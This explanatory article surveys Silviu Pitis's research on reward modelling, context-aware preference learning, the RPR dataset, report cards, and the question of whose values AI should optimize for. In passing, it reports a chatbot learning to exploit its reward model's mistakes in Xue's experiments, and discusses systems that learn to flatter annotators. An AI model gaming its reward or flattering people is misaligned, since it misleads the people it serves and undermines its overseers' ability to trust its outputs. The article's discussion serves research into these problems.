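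MoCoDA (2022) adds a learned model of how each part behaves. CoDA can only reshuffle recorded movements, whereas the model can predict what happens in new combinations of states and actions, and researchers can choose which combinations to generate. In the main robotics test, a robot arm had to sweep two boxes across a table with a hook. The original data showed it sweeping only one box at a time. Standard methods that learn from fixed data failed, but an agent trained on MoCoDA's examples succeeded.

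Maximum entropy gain exploration, or MEGA (2020), deals with goals too distant for an agent to reach by luck, such as the far end of a maze. An agent that only tries for the far end gets no reward and learns nothing. MEGA has the agent record every place it has reached, estimate which it has reached least often, and practise going there. The agent then explores from there, expanding its known territory. "Entropy" refers to how evenly its achievements are spread. On maze navigation and block stacking, MEGA needed about a tenth as much experience as the best earlier methods.

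## Preferences in language models and the question of whose values

In Pitis's reinforcement learning papers, the objectives are usually rewards that someone has already specified. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a question, so chatbot developers pay annotators to compare pairs of answers and then train a reward model on their choices.

Suppose someone asks what a mortgage is, and the reward model has to score a short answer and a thorough one. If d is the short answer's score minus the thorough answer's, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a person picks the short one:

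P(short) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Early in training, the short answer might score 1 point higher than the thorough one, which gives it a 73% chance of being chosen. If the annotator picks the thorough answer, which had a 27% chance, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the network to reduce such penalties, here by raising the thorough answer's score and lowering the short one's. Once the thorough answer leads by 1 point, the penalty for the same choice falls to 0.31.

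### What a comparison leaves out

Annotators agree only about 65% of the time on such comparisons, according to earlier studies cited in a 2024 paper by Pitis and colleagues. Some of the disagreement is carelessness, but much of it arises because the better answer depends on information missing from the question. For example, whether a short or a thorough explanation of "mortgage" is better depends on whether the user met the word in a novel or is about to buy a house. Pitis and his co-authors borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. Most judgments about chatbot answers are non-basic, since a fact about the user could reverse them.

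A standard reward model has to average over these hidden facts, in a way that few developers chose deliberately. Suppose 60% of the people asking are novel readers, who prefer the short answer by 2 points, and 40% are house buyers, who prefer the thorough one by 5. By the formula, the readers pick the short answer 88% of the time and the buyers pick the thorough one 99% of the time. The short answer therefore wins 53% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores it slightly higher, and a chatbot trained to maximize that score gives everyone the short answer. But the thorough answer is better by 0.8 points on average, because the buyers' preference is much stronger.

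Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that standard training follows the Borda rule, which ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. Harsanyi's approach is to average utilities instead, and Pitis used Harsanyi's theorem in his 2023 paper on aggregation. A developer can choose between these methods only after separating the readers from the buyers.

### Choosing a context first

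Pitis and colleagues therefore split the judgment into two steps. The first is to settle the context, for example "the user is about to buy a house", and the second is to judge the answers given that context. They credit the idea to earlier researchers, and add a bound on how wrong the result can be. Let D(c) be the true difference in value between two answers in the true context c, and let M(g) be the difference the model predicts in the context g that it has guessed. Then

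|D(c) − M(g)| ≤ |D(c) − M(c)| + |M(c) − M(g)|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it were given the context. The second is the error from inferring the wrong context. Suppose the thorough answer's true lead for a house buyer is 5. If the model would predict a lead of 4 for a buyer, the first term is 1. If it treats the buyer as a novel reader and predicts −2, the second term is 6, and the total error is 7.

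This is just the triangle inequality, so it does not show which error is larger in practice. It does show that if a model judges well in a known context, the developer's remaining problem is to find the context. Annotators could then spend their time describing the context instead of ranking ambiguous answers. However, a context that read "the preferred answer is the second one" would make judging trivial, but guessing it would be as hard as writing the ideal answer. Pitis and his co-authors conjecture that there is a smooth trade-off between how easy a context makes judging and how hard the context is to guess.

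### Building pairs that reverse

The researchers built the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset to test whether models use context. The preferred answer in every pair changes with the context, so nothing else can help a model choose. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and history, and the second covers economics. The first is preferred when the criterion is verified facts about nutrition and history, and the second when it is the effect on the food industry.

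GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote nearly all of this data. The researchers started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo picked two criteria from a changing selection of 40 categories, such as "scientific rigor" and "humor and entertainment value", and wrote an answer to suit each criterion. The researchers told it to avoid direct opposites, such as brevity and detail. They then had it review its own proposals against five requirements and warned it that most should fail. For the proposals that passed, it wrote scenarios of up to 100 words that implied a criterion without stating it, such as a student preparing for a business competition, and filtered again. This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing.

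The researchers checked 100 examples of each type without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios. They had built the dataset themselves and deliberately made the judgments easy for anyone who knew the context. High scores on it are therefore a minimum requirement for a model that uses context, and are little evidence of how the model would handle harder cases.

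### How models used the context

The researchers compared nine models. They made one, the context-aware reward model (CARM), by training an existing reward model, Mistral RM, on about 34,000 examples, some 20,000 of them from RPR. The table shows how often five of the models agreed with the labels when given the context. Multifaceted Bench is a similar collection by another group. The last two columns use real conversations from the website Chatbot Arena, with misleading instructions added. The "nonsense" instruction called for random ratings, so the ideal result is 50%. The "bad answers" instruction called for high ratings for poor answers, so a lower result is better.

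| Model | RPR criteria | RPR scenarios | Multifaceted Bench | Nonsense | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| CARM (7B) | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% | 53.5% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% | 45.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% |

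All of these models scored close to 50% on the first three tests without context, so they clearly used the context when they had it. But the last two columns show that some often ignored it. UltraRM agreed with the original human preferences 77% of the time with no added instruction, and still agreed 72% of the time when told to reward bad answers.

CARM's RPR scores are inflated because it was trained on the same kind of data, though not on the same prompts. On Multifaceted Bench, a fairer test, it beat the model it was built from by 11 points. Given the "bad answers" instruction, however, it chose almost at random when it should have reversed its preferences. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is somewhat unfair because GPT-4 Turbo had to give each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, with ties broken at random, while the Llama models could give fractional scores. All these models are now old,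 so the rankings are only of historical interest.

A more lasting result comes from adding contexts to ordinary Chatbot Arena conversations, which had none. When GPT-4 proposed a context after seeing only the prompt and the two answers, CARM's agreement with the human choices rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which answer the person had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. That context may partly reveal the choice, so 90.9% is not an achievable target. Still, the gap suggests that finding the right context is harder than judging the answers once the context is known, and the paper discusses finding it only briefly.

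Its main attempt uses five invented user profiles. GPT-4 Turbo played each user and chose between the answers in the RPR test set. It then tried to reconstruct each profile from a few of that user's choices. The table shows CARM's agreement with the users' choices when given the reconstructed profiles.

| | No profile | From 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | True profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five users | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
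| User 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |

With no profile, CARM agreed with the second user 78% of the time and with the third only 31%. Its default assumptions suited the second user and worked against the third, though nobody intended this. Thirty-two choices were enough to correct most of the mismatch. GPT-4 Turbo both wrote the profiles and made the choices. Real people's preferences may be harder to infer, because people are less consistent than a character following a one-page description.

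Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that their data is synthetic, mostly English and limited to single exchanges, and that it may not reflect all users' views. They call for data in which people supply the contexts. They measured only CARM's agreement with labels and did not train a chatbot with it. A reward model that predicts choices more accurately does not necessarily produce a better chatbot, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out.

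### Later reward models with written instructions

Xue (2025) took that further step in *PIRA*, which puts a written instruction before each question and answer, telling the reward model to judge the quality of the response. For a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, the instruction alone raised accuracy from 64.3% to 73.0% on one dataset of human preferences and from 67.2% to 69.2% on another. Xue attributes the gains to the model no longer having to work out from the data alone that its task is scoring.

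PIRA also scores each answer under six differently worded instructions and averages the results, including over several runs that randomly switch off parts of the scoring layer. Across four base models and six datasets, the full method improved average accuracy by 4 to 6 points over a standard reward model. Xue then trained chatbots against the reward models, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Quality kept rising with PIRA, but with the standard reward model it rose and then fell as the chatbot learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes. Using six instructions makes scoring take six times as much computation.

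These instructions describe a good answer in general terms, and averaging over them removes their differences as noise. Pitis and his co-authors, by contrast, treat differences between contexts as the information that matters. Averaging scores over a novel reader and a house buyer would again give one compromise score, so PIRA supports putting criteria in writing but does not solve the problem of users who want different things.

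*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) approaches that problem through causation. Users' objectives can influence both what they ask and which answers they like, which makes the data misleading. If most people who ask about programming are experts in a hurry, a reward model may learn that programming answers should be brief, and then serve beginners poorly. More data from the same users would not help. The paper recommends intervening in how preferences are collected, for example by having beginners and experts judge the same answers. This is another reason to record context during the comparison, since it may be impossible to recover later.

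### Report cards

Pitis also worked on report cards, which make a model's behaviour explicit, as context does for the standard for an answer. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them, with about ten entries per card.

Claude tended to be too general when asked to summarize all of a model's answers at once, so the researchers gave it a few questions and answers at a time. Claude wrote a short assessment of each batch and added it to the model's existing report card, merging the two when the report card grew too long. In one example, a small Llama model had to count the ways of drawing three cards of different suits from a deck. It answered 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716, but the correct answer is 4 × 13³ = 8,788. Its report card, written from other questions, already listed combinatorics as a weakness.

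A well-written card could still describe any model. To test for this, the researchers gave another language model two cards and two sets of answers to a three-question quiz, and asked it to match them. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With nine models to tell apart, accuracy was 75% in high school mathematics, 73% in physics and 62% in biology. Showing the matcher a few sample answers from each model instead of a card gave 71%, 59% and 62% in the same subjects.

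On two sets of questions about AI risk, however, sample answers did much better than cards, scoring 90% against 74% on one set and 95% against 80% on the other. Models have recognizable habits of phrasing, such as opening with "As an AI language model", which the cards omit by design. When the researchers removed such clues from the quiz answers, the cards did better than the sample answers.

A simple rule that attributed the better quiz to the model with the higher overall score reached 72% in mathematics, 70% in physics and 62% in biology. The cards beat this rule by at most 3 points on these school and college subjects. A card may still be more useful to a reader, since an overall score doesn't identify specific topics such as combinatorics. Eighteen volunteers rated excerpts above 4 out of 5 on average for relevance, informativeness and clarity. In a further test, a language model ranked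 the models from their cards alone, and its ranking matched their actual performance better than their general Chatbot Arena ratings did.

Yang and colleagues caution that the cards depend on the abilities of the model that writes them and could contain unnoticed biases. The volunteers also did not use the cards to make decisions, such as choosing a model for a job, so the benefit to users is still mostly an assumption.

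### The OpenAI grant and work since 2024

OpenAI had awarded Pitis a Superalignment Fast Grant of USD 150,000 by October 2024, when the University of Toronto published its profile of him. The grant came from a $10 million programme for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, graduate students received that amount for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

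The project studies how incomplete descriptions of the options and unstated assumptions by human supervisors affect an AI system's decisions. The mortgage question is a small example. The programme focused on larger ones, such as a million lines of code that no person can check. In those cases a supervisor has to rely on a summary, and the supervisor's judgment rests on unstated assumptions about whatever the summary omits.

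The newest selected papers on Pitis's homepage are the two from 2024, so his own descriptions are a better guide to his direction since then than his results. By June 2026, he was describing normative design as covering "goals, rewards, and abstractions" for both language model agents and reinforcement learning agents. Including abstractions fits the question behind the grant, because choosing an abstraction means deciding which details an agent may ignore.

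### Whose values

Pitis told the University of Toronto that his main research question had always been what AI should optimize for and, if its objective combines values from across society, whose values count and with what weights. He draws on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. A classic difficulty is that majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each voter's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks three policies A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so an agent that followed majorities would have no best option. Pitis argues that as agents grow stronger and their decisions more complex, people should demand that the agents' objectives be consistent.

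He also rejects the common description of alignment as making AI do what humans want. He says the target is "what humans are trying to align to", an ideal that people have in the back of their minds and only partly live up to. He treats human behaviour as evidence about that ideal, or "almost as a proxy to it". This view is attractive because a system that treated annotators' choices as final would learn to flatter if they picked flattering answers over honest ones, even if they regretted those choices on reflection.

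But somebody has to decide what the ideal is. Flattery is an easy case because few people would defend it. Suppose instead that one family wants a chatbot to be frank with a dying relative and another thinks frankness would be cruel. A developer who believes the ideal is frankness can dismiss the second family's choices as errors in the proxy, and no further evidence about what people choose could prove the developer wrong. Pitis concedes that "we don't really know" what the ideal is, which makes it more important to know who gets to interpret it. The university's profile adds that no algorithm can satisfy every definition of fairness, so someone has to choose among those too.

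Pitis's papers don't answer this question directly, but they offer two partial answers. One is to impose conditions on the form of the ideal. The 2024 paper averages utilities partly because this satisfies axioms that arguably suit "ideal" preference judgments, and the 2023 theorem constrains how objectives can be combined over time. Such conditions exclude incoherent ideals, such as the voting cycle. But each of the two families can be coherent, so the conditions are not enough to choose between them or to set the weights.

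The other reply is to state the assumptions openly so that people can dispute them. For a test of harmlessness, Pitis and colleagues wrote a context in which a good response "refuses to acknowledge or engage with harmful requests or content". Anyone can object that refusing to acknowledge a request is sometimes the wrong way to handle it. In an ordinary reward model, the same assumption would be hidden among billions of parameters. Written contexts also allow different answers for different users, so the two families need not share one rule. This works well for private matters but less well when one user's choice affects other people. It also leaves open who writes the contexts when users do not.

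Preference training cannot avoid ideals altogether. Annotators agree only 65% of the time, so there is no single human view to follow, and training on their raw choices means adopting the Borda rule, which favored the novel readers over the house buyers. The objection therefore applies to standard practice at least as much as to Pitis's view, and he is explicit about the choice.

The MINT Research Lab at Johns Hopkins University tries to reduce dependence on any one ideal. Because reasonable people disagree about moral verdicts, it mainly tests how models reason: whether they identify what matters, connect it to reasons, use those reasons to reach a verdict and stay coherent across cases. The lab admits that standards of good reasoning are also disputed, though plausibly less so. Its tests could show that a chatbot had weighed both frankness and kindness before replying to the dying relative,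 but the chatbot would still have to choose what to say.
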